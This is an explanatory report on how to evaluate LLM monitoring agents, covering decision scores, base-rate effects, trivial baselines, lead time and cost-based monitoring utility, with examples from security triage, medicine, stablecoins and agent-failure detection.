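# Evaluating LLM monitoring agents: decision accuracy, monitoring utility and reasoning quality

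## What a monitoring agent produces and how its decisions are scored

A monitoring agent is a large language model (LLM) system that watches a stream of cases, investigates them with software tools, decides which ones need a person's attention, and writes a report on what it found. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) lists triaging medical records, flagging fraudulent transactions and investigating security incidents among the jobs that people now give to LLM agents.

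Computer security offers well-documented examples of monitoring agents. Many large organisations run a security operations centre (SOC), a team that works through alerts from detection software. Tens of thousands can arrive in a day, nearly all of them harmless. An analyst either closes an alert or escalates it for deeper investigation. Wrongly closing an alert is hard to undo because, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out, nobody may look at it again. A monitoring agent takes over this first sorting. Google includes one in its security product. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, it starts five minutes after an alert by default and takes about a minute on average.

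The monitoring agents discussed here watch something in the world, such as logins, payments or patients. Other research covers the monitoring of AI agents themselves. Its methods often carry over, because both jobs involve finding evidence and then interpreting it. For example, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests how well LLMs pick out the consequential decisions in another agent's work and connect them to evidence. It reports that better retrieval of evidence can go together with a weaker understanding of the decision. There is no obvious reason for this to happen only when the evidence concerns an AI.

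### One alert, from arrival to report

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes an investigation step by step. The alert concerns a web server and says only "Suspicious behaviour". The researchers made up the alert but took the logs from a public dataset, selecting a half hour when an attacker was trying to get into the server.

The system begins with a fixed query that counts the events in the logs and lists the most frequent warnings and network addresses. An LLM receives this overview along with the alert and draws up a plan, which ordinary code then runs. The LLM can choose from a list of prepared queries, write one database query, and search the text logs for keywords. In the published example, the plan was to retrieve the most common warnings, the addresses sending and receiving the most suspicious traffic, and any messages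 containing strings such as "password", "upload" or "shell".

A second call to the LLM summarises the results: 286 failed logins, all for a user called daryl and all from the address 127.0.0.1, together with repeated attempts to reach a login page. A third call takes the summary and returns the verdict "malicious", with a confidence of 0.9. It adds next steps, among them resetting daryl's password and turning on multi-factor authentication. (127.0.0.1 is the address a computer uses for itself, so the verdict can be right while the origin of the attack remains unexplained.)

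The investigation made a large difference to the verdicts. Eilertsen and colleagues also tested a baseline in which the LLM received the alert and the overview and had to decide without investigating. They ran each of four models 100 times this way, and no run identified the attack as malicious. With the investigation, between 81% and 100% of runs did, depending on the model. All of these runs used the same attack, so they are better evidence of the system's consistency than of how it would handle other attacks.

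### Verdict, trace and report

A run like this produces three outputs. The **verdict** is the final decision on the case, such as escalate or dismiss. The **trace** records, in order, the tool calls with their arguments and results, the written reasoning, and the verdict. The **report** is the text the agent writes for its reader, with findings, evidence and a recommended action. Google Cloud's interface shows all three as a "disposition" with a confidence level, a timeline of the investigation, and a summary with suggested next steps.

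How much an evaluator can learn from a trace depends on what the system records. Tsegai and colleagues keep every query with its arguments and results, and they separate queries that the server rejected from queries that ran and matched nothing. Without that separation, an evaluator could mistake a rejected query, which is no evidence about the case, for an empty result, which is at least evidence that one particular search found nothing.

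*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for agents in general, between outcomes (whether the agent completed the task and how good its output is) and the capabilities behind them, such as tool use and planning. A monitoring agent's verdicts and reports are outcomes, and evaluators need the trace to see how the agent arrived at them.

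The products can differ in quality within the same run, which is the practical reason for scoring them separately. Amouyal and colleagues simulate a company with more than 300 employees and 600,000 logged events, plant an attack in the logs, and give the agent only a brief alert. They score the trace by the share of attack events that came up during the investigation, and the report partly by the share of expected conclusions it contains. In one test, they split the work among several specialised agents running on the same model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the investigations brought up 64% of the attack events, but the reports contained only 37% of the expected conclusions. With Claude Opus 4.7, the share of attack events was only somewhat higher, at 71%, but the reports contained 91% of the expected conclusions.

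### Scoring the verdicts

To score verdicts, an evaluator needs a label for what each case really was. Tsegai and colleagues take their labels from recorded data with annotated attacks. They count an alert as an attack if it matches an annotated event and as benign otherwise. Google Cloud compares its agent's verdict with a human analyst's verdict on the same alert and calls the result "verdict alignment". This measures agreement with experts, who can also be wrong.

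Each verdict then falls into one of four groups. A *true positive* is a real event that the agent raised an alert about, and a *false negative* is a real event that it dismissed. A *false positive* is an alert about a harmless case, and a *true negative* is a harmless case that the agent dismissed. A table of the four counts is called a confusion matrix. Here is one for an invented Agent A, which handled 1,000 cases with 50 real events among them:

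| | Agent A raises an alert | Agent A dismisses the case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives | 50 |
| No real event | 40 false positives | 910 true negatives | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Security tools often use these terms to describe whether the *incoming* alert was justified, rather than whether the agent's verdict was correct, which can be confusing. In one case from Tsegai and colleagues, a user had logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. One component of their system gave a proposed verdict of attack, with a confidence of 0.95. A second produced the counterargument that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and a third closed the alert on that basis. The final decision was "False Positive", which was correct because the incoming alert was false. In a confusion matrix of the agent's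 verdicts, that correct dismissal is a true negative, while the first proposal would have been a false positive if it had stood. From here on, all four terms refer to the agent's verdict.

The usual decision scores follow from the counts (TP stands for true positives, FN for false negatives, and so on):

| Score | Formula | Agent A |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
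| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 40 / 80 = 0.50 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 40 / 50 = 0.80 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.80 / 1.30 = 0.615 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Precision is the share of alerts that concern a real event. Agent A's precision is 0.5, so half of the alerts it sends to an analyst are false alarms. Recall is the share of real events that reach the analyst. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary average (0.65 in this case) is. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so the 910 correct dismissals do not affect it, and a false alarm lowers it exactly as much as a missed event does.

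"False-positive rate" does not always have the same denominator, so it helps to check the denominators before comparing two rates. The standard definition is FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that set off an alert, which for Agent A is 40 / 950, or 4.2%. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes security centres with false-positive rates near 99%, but there the term means the share of *alerts* that turn out to be false, which for Agent A is 50%. The paper also gives a rate of 14.2% for its own system, calculated over the cases that the system classified as not needing action.

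All of this assumes that the agent either raises an alert or doesn't, but many agents have a third option. Eilertsen and colleagues allow the verdict "uncertain" and count it as wrong whatever the label. GPT-5-mini answered "malicious" in all 100 runs on the attack logs and "uncertain" in all 100 on harmless logs from the same server. Its accuracy was therefore 100% on one set and 0% on the other, or 50% overall, although it never missed the attack and never called harmless activity malicious. If every "uncertain" case goes to an analyst, the model has escalated everything and saved no work, so the low score seems about right. If those cases can wait in a low-priority queue, the score is too harsh. Wei and colleagues classify cases with insufficient evidence as a subtype of "non-actionable", so an inconclusive investigation counts as a dismissal. An evaluation should state its rule for such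 cases, because the choice can change scores considerably.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires a risk score for each case instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain it in terms of pairs. Take one random case with the event and one without. AUROC is the probability that the case with the event has the higher score:

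AUROC = P(score of a random real event > score of a random non-event), with ties counting as half.

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC is 0.91, meaning that in 91% of pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour, the malignant one had the higher estimated risk. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores so, as they note, dividing every estimate by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though doctors relying on the new numbers would advise against advanced surgery for women at extremely high risk.

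Calculating the AUROC of Agent A's underlying risk scores requires a score for every case and a comparison across all 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs, so Agent A's counts are not enough. An evaluator who ranks cases by an agent's confidence in its verdicts must first reverse the values for "benign" verdicts, because a confidence of 0.9 in "benign" means a low risk.

### Utility, reasoning quality and case studies

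Decision scores cover only an agent's verdicts. Judging the rest of its work requires a few more terms, including monitoring utility, which has no agreed standard definition. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, uses "utility" for the share of positive cases a monitor catches while its false alarms stay under a cap. In one exploratory test, a change of training objective lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection under a 10% cap from 78% to 81%. A variant with a 5% cap made detection worse, so the test shows only that the two measures can move in opposite directions. Google Cloud's *Monitor Triage and Investigation Agent (TIN) performance with dashboards* treats time saved as a sign of the agent's value. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses the category "efficiency" for value relative to cost. In medicine,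 Van Calster and colleagues ask whether using a model leads to better decisions on average, once the harms of both false alarms and misses are counted.

The medical version comes closest to what a buyer or operator wants to know, and this report uses a broader form of it from here on. **Monitoring utility** is how much better off the user is with the agent's alerts and reports than without them, after accounting for their downsides. An agent can have high recall but little utility, for example if its alerts come too late for anyone to act.

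**Reasoning quality** is whether the agent gathered enough relevant evidence, read it correctly, and drew a conclusion that the evidence supports. An agent can fail on any of these and still reach the right verdict. The human graders in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) used similar criteria. They checked whether the facts an agent cited were really there, whether its decision followed from them, and whether it had addressed all the key considerations.

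A **case study** is a close reading of one run, chosen by a stated rule and reported with its evidence. Wei and colleagues publish five short ones, each with the event, the reasoning steps and the final report. In one, the same account logs in from London at 10:15 and from New York at 10:45. The agent looks up the recent logins, works out that nobody can travel some 5,500 km in half an hour, and marks the alert for action. The example shows how the system works, but the researchers give no rule for choosing the five, so a reader can't tell whether it usually works this well.

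## What decision scores leave out

Agent A, the invented agent in the tables above, had an accuracy of 95% on 1,000 cases. A monitor that never raised an alert would have had the same accuracy, because 950 of the cases were harmless. But it would have sent none of the 50 real events to an analyst, while Agent A sent 40.

Decision scores can mislead in both directions. They can make a useful agent look poor, and they can make a useless one look good.

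### Useful work that earns no points

Decision scores count a false positive the same however long it takes an analyst to resolve. Suppose an agent escalates a burst of night-time logins as an attack and notes in its report that they all came from the company's own backup server. The verdict is wrong, but an analyst who reads the report can close the case in a minute. Without that detail, the same false alarm might have taken an hour.

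A good report compensates less for a missed event than for a false alarm, because nobody may look at a dismissed case again. Anyone who cites good reports to defend an agent's errors should therefore specify whether those errors are missed events or false alarms.

Runs that end in a wrong verdict often contain the right answer. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) studies root-cause analysis, in which agents work out what caused a fault in a software system. With its most accurate set of tools, the model Qwen3.7-Plus chose the wrong cause in 16.4% of cases. But across the tests, it had considered the true cause in 84–95% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer. An engineer who saw all the causes it considered might have picked the right one.

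That value is only potential, though, because a cause that appears in the trace may never reach the report. This agent also tended to look for evidence that supported its current candidate. When it used a tool to gather evidence for a wrong candidate, it kept that candidate 83% of the time. A report built on such evidence could make the reader more confident in the wrong answer.

A confusion matrix also doesn't record timing. An agent gets one true positive whether it flags a stolen password within five minutes or two days later, when the thief may already have copied everything of interest.

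### Real problems that the labels miss

An evaluation records a false positive when the agent flags something the label marks as acceptable, but sometimes the label is wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that checked contracts for violations and flagged one that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The software that turned human feedback into labels had a bug that made it label a contract as compliant whenever a certain string was missing from the metadata, even if the annotator's written comment described a violation. The evaluation therefore recorded the agent's correct answer as a false positive.

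Labels can also be incomplete without any bug. In *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), a system read scientific papers and listed limitations that the papers did not mention. The researchers checked 100 of its outputs that matched nothing in the reference list and judged that 67 were not strictly errors. Forty described a real limitation in more detail than the list did, and 27 were plausible concerns missing from the list. These counts call for some caution because the researchers were grading their own system.

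*Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026) found a similar effect in image recognition. Counting correct detections of objects that nobody had annotated would raise precision from 55.5% to about 88%. Such audits depend on judgement. In a test on 100 detections, one author estimated that 62.5% were valid, or 71.6% if background regions counted as objects. Neither system is a monitor, but a security team or a hospital can have the same problem because it can only label the events it knows about.

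A fair audit of the labels has to recheck a sample of dismissed cases as well as the false alarms, and it has to treat every system in the comparison the same way. Rechecking only the false alarms gives a one-sided result. Suppose reviewers find that 10 of Agent A's 40 false alarms were real events. Its precision rises from 0.50 to 50/80, or 0.63. But if labellers missed those events, they probably also missed some among the 910 dismissals labelled correct. If 18 of those (about 2%) were real, the total number of real events is 78, and recall falls from 0.80 to 50/78, or 0.64. F1 hardly changes, rising from 0.615 to 0.633.

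### Right verdicts without evidence

The opposite error is to credit an agent for a verdict it had no good reason to reach. *DataTrace* (2026) has agents trace data faults to their root cause, and scores both the answer and the evidence they collected. Of 326 correct diagnoses of explicit failures, 75 (23%) lacked sufficient evidence. Accuracy in finding the cause rose from 0.195 to 0.688 as models became more capable, but requiring evidence lowered the scores at every level of capability. Control experiments suggested that the description of the symptom sometimes revealed the answer. An agent that relies on such hints may do badly when real faults come with less helpful descriptions.

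Low evidence scores also need checking. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) examines three runs in which the agent named the right component and cause but scored zero for evidence. In general, a zero like that could mean that the agent made a lucky guess or that it used good evidence that wasn't on the scorer's list. An evaluator has to read the trace to find out which.

### Rare events

Most monitors watch for rare events, so the answer "nothing is wrong" is nearly always correct. Take 10,000 cases with 20 real events, and a monitor with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor catches 18 of the 20 events. It also raises about 100 false alarms, which is 1% of the 9,980 harmless cases. Its scores are:

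- precision: 18 / 118, or about 15%
- accuracy: (18 + 9,880) / 10,000, or about 99.0%
- F1: 36 / 138, or 0.26

If 20 of 10,000 cases are harmful, a monitor that never alerts is right about the other 9,980, so its accuracy is 99.8% even though it catches nothing. Choosing by accuracy alone could therefore favor this monitor over one that catches harmful cases but also raises some false alarms.

Switching a monitor off turns its true positives into misses and its false positives into correct dismissals, so accuracy rises whenever false positives outnumber true ones, which means whenever precision is below 50%. (Agent A had 40 of each, hence the tie.) Accuracy gives equal weight to misses and false alarms. If a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, a monitor with 15% precision can be well worth having.

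Precision has its own weakness, which is that it depends on how common the events are. If *p* is the share of cases that are real events, then:

precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*))

Here is the same monitor, with its recall of 0.9 and false-alarm rate of 1%, on four different mixes of cases:

| Share of real events | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 5% | 83% |
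| 1% | 48% |
| 0.2% (20 in 10,000) | 15% |

A vendor who tests on a balanced set can report 99% precision for a monitor whose alerts will mostly be false in use, where the behavior it looks for is much rarer. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report this problem with their own detector, which looks for failed runs of customer-service agents. Its precision was 0.98 on a test set in which 87% of the runs were failures, but they calculate that it would drop to 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and to 0.06 if 1% did.

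A trivial rule can get a high F1 when most runs are failures. In this set, 144 of the 165 runs were failures, so a monitor that called every run a failure would have an F1 of 0.93. The detector, with its threshold set to flag no more than about 10% of good runs, had an F1 of 0.77.

### Six agents watching stablecoins

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency with a target price, usually one US dollar, and it "depegs" when its market price moves away from that target. *StableEval Arena* (Wan, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested six agent systems on 507 historical cases. Each case gave the agent 30 days of price and market data for one of three stablecoins, and the agent had to predict whether the next seven days would be "stable", "watch" (mild trouble) or "stress". All six systems ran on Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, without web browsing, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can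 do and are more useful as a lesson in evaluation.

As software, the agents worked perfectly. They returned a valid answer in all 507 cases, at a cost of about a cent or less per case. As monitors they did very badly:

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Stress cases caught, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "stable" | 87.0% | 0.310 | 0 |
| Assume the recent past continues | 67.3% | 0.387 | 7 |
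| Simple logistic model | 64.1% | 0.402 | 8 |
| The six agents | 35.3–47.1% | 0.248–0.304 | 1–2 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rare "stress" label counts as much as the common "stable" one. Even on this measure, all six agents did worse than always answering "stable". Their average recall across the three labels was higher than that rule's (0.40–0.44 against 0.33) because they caught most of the "watch" cases. In doing so, they also gave a warning of some kind in more than half of the calm weeks.

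Wan and colleagues also ran a narrower audit of sustained depegs, in which the price was at least one cent off target for three hours in a row. There were only three such events, and all six agents missed all of them. This is weak evidence, because a monitor that catches half of all depegs would still miss three in a row one time in eight. Having six agents adds little, since they shared a model and saw the same three events. The rule that assumes the past continues caught one of the three, but raised severe false alarms in 14.9% of the other cases. The broader set of 21 stress cases, 19 of which every agent missed, is better evidence.

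The mix of cases strongly affected the comparison. In a second test, the researchers kept all the "watch" and "stress" cases but cut the number of stable ones from 441 to 54. Five of the six agents then had a higher macro-F1 than every baseline. From this test alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded that the agents were better than simple rules. Neither test measures timing, since the label is the same whether the price slips in the first hour or on the seventh day.

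### Always blaming the last step

Labels can be easy to predict for reasons other than rarity. Naagarajan and Streif studied monitors that identify the step at which a failure became unavoidable, using runs from simulated airline and retail customer service. A rule that always picks the last step, without reading anything, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of runs. The researchers' own method, which reads the model's internal activations, was right 31%, 53% and 12% of the time. GPT-4o, given the full runs, also did worse than the rule on all three sets.

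This is because of how the failures were labeled. In most of them, the agent gave up and handed the customer over to a human. No single step made such a failure unavoidable, so by convention the label went to the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last.

Naagarajan and Streif looked for failures with a genuine decisive step by replaying the runs and checking at each point whether the correct actions could still produce the right final database state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a step after which this became impossible. On a set of 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best rule based on position alone was right 44.2% of the time, against 42.5% for random guessing, which does this well because many of the runs are very short. The scores of up to 96% came from the labelling convention rather than from any ability to find decisive steps.

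The same convention made LLM judges look worse than they were. An open model, Mistral-Small-24B, scored 41% on one set of airline runs and 5% on another. When the researchers told it that giving up counted as the decisive step, its scores rose to 85% and 31%. It still trailed the last-step rule, but much of its earlier shortfall came from not being told what counted as decisive.

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting the gain over a baseline in place of raw accuracy. The evaluator:

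1. scores three rules that always name the first, middle or last step, along with random guessing
2. picks the best of the three rules on a random half of the runs and scores it on the other half, repeating this over many splits
3. subtracts that rule's accuracy from the method's accuracy, and reports the difference with a confidence interval and a significance test
4. corrects for multiple comparisons if there are several methods or datasets.

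Some results show real skill even when compared with rules that always name a step in a fixed position. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, six of ten published results beat these rules. The best named the right step 51.6% of the time, against 15.9% for always naming the first step. But on one part of the data, the best result in the original benchmark paper was 8.6%, lower than the 12.1% from always naming the last step.

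The choice of trivial rule also affects the comparison. On the other part of the benchmark, the original paper's best result was 25.4%, which is well above 15.9% but slightly below the 26.0% obtained by always naming the second step. An evaluator should try several trivial rules before concluding that a method beats them.

### A trivial baseline for every score

The practical rule is to put a trivial baseline, run on the same cases, next to every score. Different scores need different baselines:

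| Score | Trivial rule | What the rule gets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Never alert | 99.8% with 20 events in 10,000 cases |
| Recall | Always alert | 100% |
| F1 | Always alert | 0.93 with 144 events in 165 cases |
| AUROC | Rank runs by number of steps | 0.72 on Naagarajan and Streif's data, against 0.79 for their detector |
| Alert load (how many cases go to a person) | Never alert | Zero, with every attack missed, as Tsegai and colleagues point out |
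| Share of valid outputs | Always answer "stable" | 100% in Wan and colleagues' test |

An agent that always gives the same answer won't do well on both recall and alert load, so reporting both is safer. Beating a trivial rule is also a weak test, and a buyer will usually want to know whether the agent beats what the organisation already uses.

### What published evaluations measure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026, and recorded which measures appeared in them. One paper can appear in several rows:

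| Measure | Papers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Task success or completion | 51 |
| Precision, recall or F1 | 34 |
| Cost or token use | 32 |
| Time | 25 |
| Accuracy | 23 |
| Error rates | 12 |
| Hallucination | 11 |
| Quality of reports or explanations | 11 |
| Assessment by experts or users | 5 |
| Accuracy of tool calls | 1 |

The review covers all kinds of security agents, including ones that break into systems or repair code, so its percentages are not specific to monitoring agents. Task success is a natural measure for an agent whose job is to break into a test server. Still, a buyer would learn little from many of the papers about how an agent works or whether people can use what it writes. Twenty-nine of them include no measure of the agent's process.

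Comparisons were more common. Thirty-six papers compared the agent with non-AI tools, 28 with other agents and 27 with older machine-learning methods. Only 12 compared it with humans, and only nine with a plain LLM without the agent's planning and tools. The review has no separate category for trivial rules, so it is unclear how many of the reported scores are better than a trivial rule would achieve.

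A few papers instead left out task success. The evaluation of Cognitive SOC, a system that writes evidence-backed accounts of security alerts, reported a hallucination rate of 0.1% on 1,000 alerts, but a report can cite its evidence faithfully and still reach the wrong conclusion. Nie and colleagues found that the evaluation measured the system's process and reports, but not whether it accomplished its security task.

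### "Value beyond F1"

An agent with a poor F1 may still be useful. Its reports may help readers correct mistakes, its alerts may come early, or its false alarms may be real events that the labels missed. But until someone tests for these benefits, the poor F1 is better evidence than a developer's claim that the agent "adds value beyond F1". Evaluators can test for the first by comparing readers' final decisions with and without the report, for the second by recording when the alerts arrived, and for the third by having reviewers recheck a mix of alerts and dismissals without knowing which is which.

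*PSEBench* (2026) shows that parts of an agent's reasoning can be scored along with its decision. Its agents decide whether a written policy requires a patient-safety event in a hospital to be reported. The benchmark scores the verdict and whether the agent found the right clause, cited the right legal basis and covered the conditions that decide the case. The researchers could score each part because they generated every case from a policy clause and so knew the right answers. Real cases rarely come with these answers. Even where they do, high scores would show only that the rationale contains the right material, not that the agent is useful, since even an accurate critic can do harm.

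The stablecoin agents are a good test of the claim. Their stress recall could be considered unfair because it counts a "watch" label on a stress week as a miss, even though the label might have put someone on guard. Checking this would require counting how many of the missed stress weeks had a "watch" label and comparing that share with the rate in calm weeks. Depending on the agent, between 54% and 68% of calm weeks also got a warning, nearly always "watch". Unless the share among stress weeks is clearly higher, the label gave the user no information about the danger.

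## Measuring monitoring utility: cost, timing and workload

Suppose a second hypothetical agent, Agent B, processes the same 1,000 cases as Agent A. It catches 32 of the 50 real events, misses 18 and raises 22 false alarms. Agent A caught 40, missed 10 and raised 40 false alarms. Both have an F1 of 0.615. Analysts have 26 fewer alerts to review with B, but B misses eight more events. The choice between them therefore depends on the cost of a review and the cost of a missed event, which F1 does not take into account.

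Measuring monitoring utility means putting those costs in. The steps are:

1. Name the person who reads the alerts and the action that an alert allows.
2. Choose the unit to count, such as an alert, an episode or a day.
3. Find the last moment at which the action still helps.
4. Put a price on a review, a miss and a late alert.
5. Replay past cases in time order, showing the agent nothing from later.
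6. Compare the result with having no monitor and with a simple rule.

The first four steps don't require an agent. They are best finished before anyone sees results, because someone who picks the prices afterwards can make either A or B rank higher.

### The reader and the action

An alert that nobody can act on takes up review time without preventing any harm. An alert about a stolen password may go to an analyst who can lock the account, while one about a training run that is going wrong may go to an engineer or to a script that stops the run automatically.

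The action also determines how likely an event has to be before an alert is worthwhile. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but has a 1% chance of an equally harmful side effect. It is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. In the same way, a monitor can afford more false alarms when the response to its alerts works well. (Whether readers really respond, and whether it helps, needs a test of its own.)

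### Alerts, episodes or days

A monitor can score very differently when measured by episode rather than by time window. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, on about 90 hours of recordings cut into ten-second windows. One detector, a model trained on heart recordings, recognised 99.8% of the windows with the abnormal rhythm. Those windows belonged to 47 episodes, and the system built on this detector issued an alert in only 12 of them. The system required three abnormal windows in a row before alerting, which 14 of the episodes never produced, and it also held back repeated alerts.

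A patient who wants to know about each episode should look at the second figure. Here are all four versions of the system, with the episode counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Version | Episodes with an alert, of 47 | False alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule based on the timing of heartbeats | 24 | 4.1 |
| Trained detector | 12 | 0.2 |
| Detector plus simple rule | 12 | 3.4 |
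| Detector, simple rule and an LLM that judges urgency | 15 | 3.9 |

The LLM caught three additional episodes and added roughly 40 false alerts over the whole test, or about 13 for each extra episode. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the LLM had no clear net benefit. The simple rule alone caught nine more episodes than the full system, with only slightly more false alerts.

Days can also be the right unit for measuring workload. If a team opens its queue once each morning, it may handle ten alerts about one outage in a single review.

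### The last useful moment

**Lead time** is the time between an alert and the event it warns of. How much is enough depends on how quickly the person reading the alert can act. If an analyst takes 30 minutes to reach an alert and another 10 to lock the account, an alert that comes 20 minutes before a thief copies files is too late to prevent the theft.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that ordinary scores can be a poor guide to whether an alarm comes early enough to be useful. They studied a fault in which a language model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches its length limit. A rule based only on length has an almost perfect AUROC, because every looping response reaches the limit. But it can't raise an alarm until then, when stopping the response no longer saves anything. Several monitors that read the model's internal activations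 had about the same AUROC as one another, although one flagged more than three times as much of the text just before the loop as the others did.

They therefore mark where each loop begins and measure lead time from there. On two of the three models they tested, the median first alarm from these monitors came 137 to 232 tokens (word fragments) before the loop began. On the third, it came after the loop had started.

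Two precautions from this work apply to any monitor. The first is to report lead time together with recall, because lead time covers only the failures that the monitor caught. Otherwise, a monitor that catches only one failure in fifty, but catches it very early, would appear to perform well. The second is to compare lead times with those of alarms raised at random, because even a random alarm will usually precede a failure that comes late in a case.

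Many evaluations measure lead time from a more convenient point, such as the end of the run. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that warns when an LLM agent's run is heading for failure. Two older methods caught 81–100% of the failed runs on three of the four benchmarks, but their alerts came just before the end. The new monitor caught 56–93% across the four benchmarks and gave much more notice. But because its training labels record only whether a run failed, the paper counts lead time back from the end of the run, and some runs may have been impossible to recover long before then.

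*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of failure monitors for robots, counts an alarm as early if it comes before the time of the shortest successful attempt. Its monitor caught 48% of failures early on one set of tasks, compared with 39% for a version that did not keep learning. The paper notes that an early alarm in this sense is not the same as one that comes while the robot can still recover.

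LLMs can be slow to recognise failure in their own work. In *BAGEN* (2026), models playing the puzzle game Sokoban had to predict whether they could still finish within their budget. In runs that went on to fail, they still answered yes more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. The answers changed sharply only in the last fifth.

If nobody knows how late an alert can arrive and still be useful, an evaluator can report recall at several lead times, such as the share of events caught at least five minutes, an hour and a day ahead.

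### Pricing reviews, misses and late alerts

The simplest cost model has two prices. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, charge a cost *C* for every alert, true or false, and a loss *L* for every missed event. An event caught in time costs only its review. Then:

total cost = *C* × alerts + *L* × missed events

Dividing the total cost by the number of cases gives the **expected cost** per case. The total should also include the cost of running the agent, omitted here to keep the arithmetic short.

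Suppose a review takes one hour and a missed event causes 20 hours of work. Agent A's 80 alerts cost 80 hours and its 10 misses cost 200, for a total of 280. The table compares this with B, with no monitor and with a person reviewing every case:

| | Agent A | Agent B | No monitor | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 80 | 54 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Missed events | 10 | 18 | 50 | 0 |
| Alert load | 8.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 100% |
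| Negative predictive value | 98.9% | 98.1% | 95.0% | none |
| Cost if a miss costs 20 hours | 280 | 414 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost if a miss costs 2 hours | 100 | 90 | 100 | 1,000 |

At 20 hours per miss, A is clearly the better choice. At two hours, B is slightly better and A saves nothing at all. The ranking changes where the two costs are equal:

80 + 10*L* = 54 + 18*L*, so *L* = 3.25 hours

If each miss loses two hours, ranking the options by total time lost gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with B at 96% and both A and no monitor at 95%. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, and here each adds a net one hour, because catching the event would have required a one-hour review anyway. Choosing a monitor by accuracy therefore means counting a miss as two hours lost, which few teams that run one would accept. Yet when Flores and colleagues used an LLM to survey 2,610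 papers from three 2024 conferences, they found that at two of the conferences more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-no classifiers reported accuracy.

The table gives **alert load** as a share of all cases. **Negative predictive value** is TN / (TN + FN), the share of dismissed cases that were harmless. Tsegai and colleagues use it to judge how far a security team can trust an agent's decisions to close cases. Like accuracy, it is high for any monitor of rare events, and it is 95% here with no monitor at all. The share of dismissed cases that hide a real event is easier to interpret, and it is one in 92 for A and one in 53 for B. At an hour per case, someone who rechecked everything A dismissed would spend 92 hours for each event found, which is worthwhile only if missing an event is worse than losing 92 hours of work.

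#### Alerts that come too late

The simplest way to account for a late alert is to count both the time spent reviewing it and the hours lost to a miss. Suppose 16 of A's 40 catches come too late to help. A then has 26 effective misses and a total of 80 + 26 × 20 = 600 hours, although its recall, precision and F1 have not changed. If all of B's catches are in time, its total is 414 hours, which is now much better than A's. Seven late catches by A would have been enough to put B ahead.

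A late alert often saves something, and a very early one can be a nuisance. A competition on predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, used a more gradual scale. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, describe how it scored a yes-or-no prediction for every hour of a patient's stay:

- A correct warning earned the most six hours before onset and still earned something up to three hours after it.
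- A warning more than 12 hours ahead lost a little, as did any warning for a patient who never developed sepsis.
- Failing to warn cost more and more from six hours before onset.

The organisers scaled total utility so that never warning scored 0 and a perfect system scored 1. In two hospital systems that had supplied training data, entries with a higher AUROC tended to have higher utility (rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84). In a third, which had supplied none, the correlation was 0.05, so a higher AUROC there was almost no indication of higher utility as the organisers defined it. The organisers chose the weights in the utility score by judgement, and they say a hospital can substitute its own.

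#### Reviews that are quicker, or that never happen

One hour per review is also an assumption, and the actual time depends partly on the quality of the report. If A's reports are good enough to halve the time, reviewing its alerts takes 40 hours instead of 80, and A is cheaper than B whatever the price of a miss. An evaluator should therefore time real reviews, including those of false alarms.

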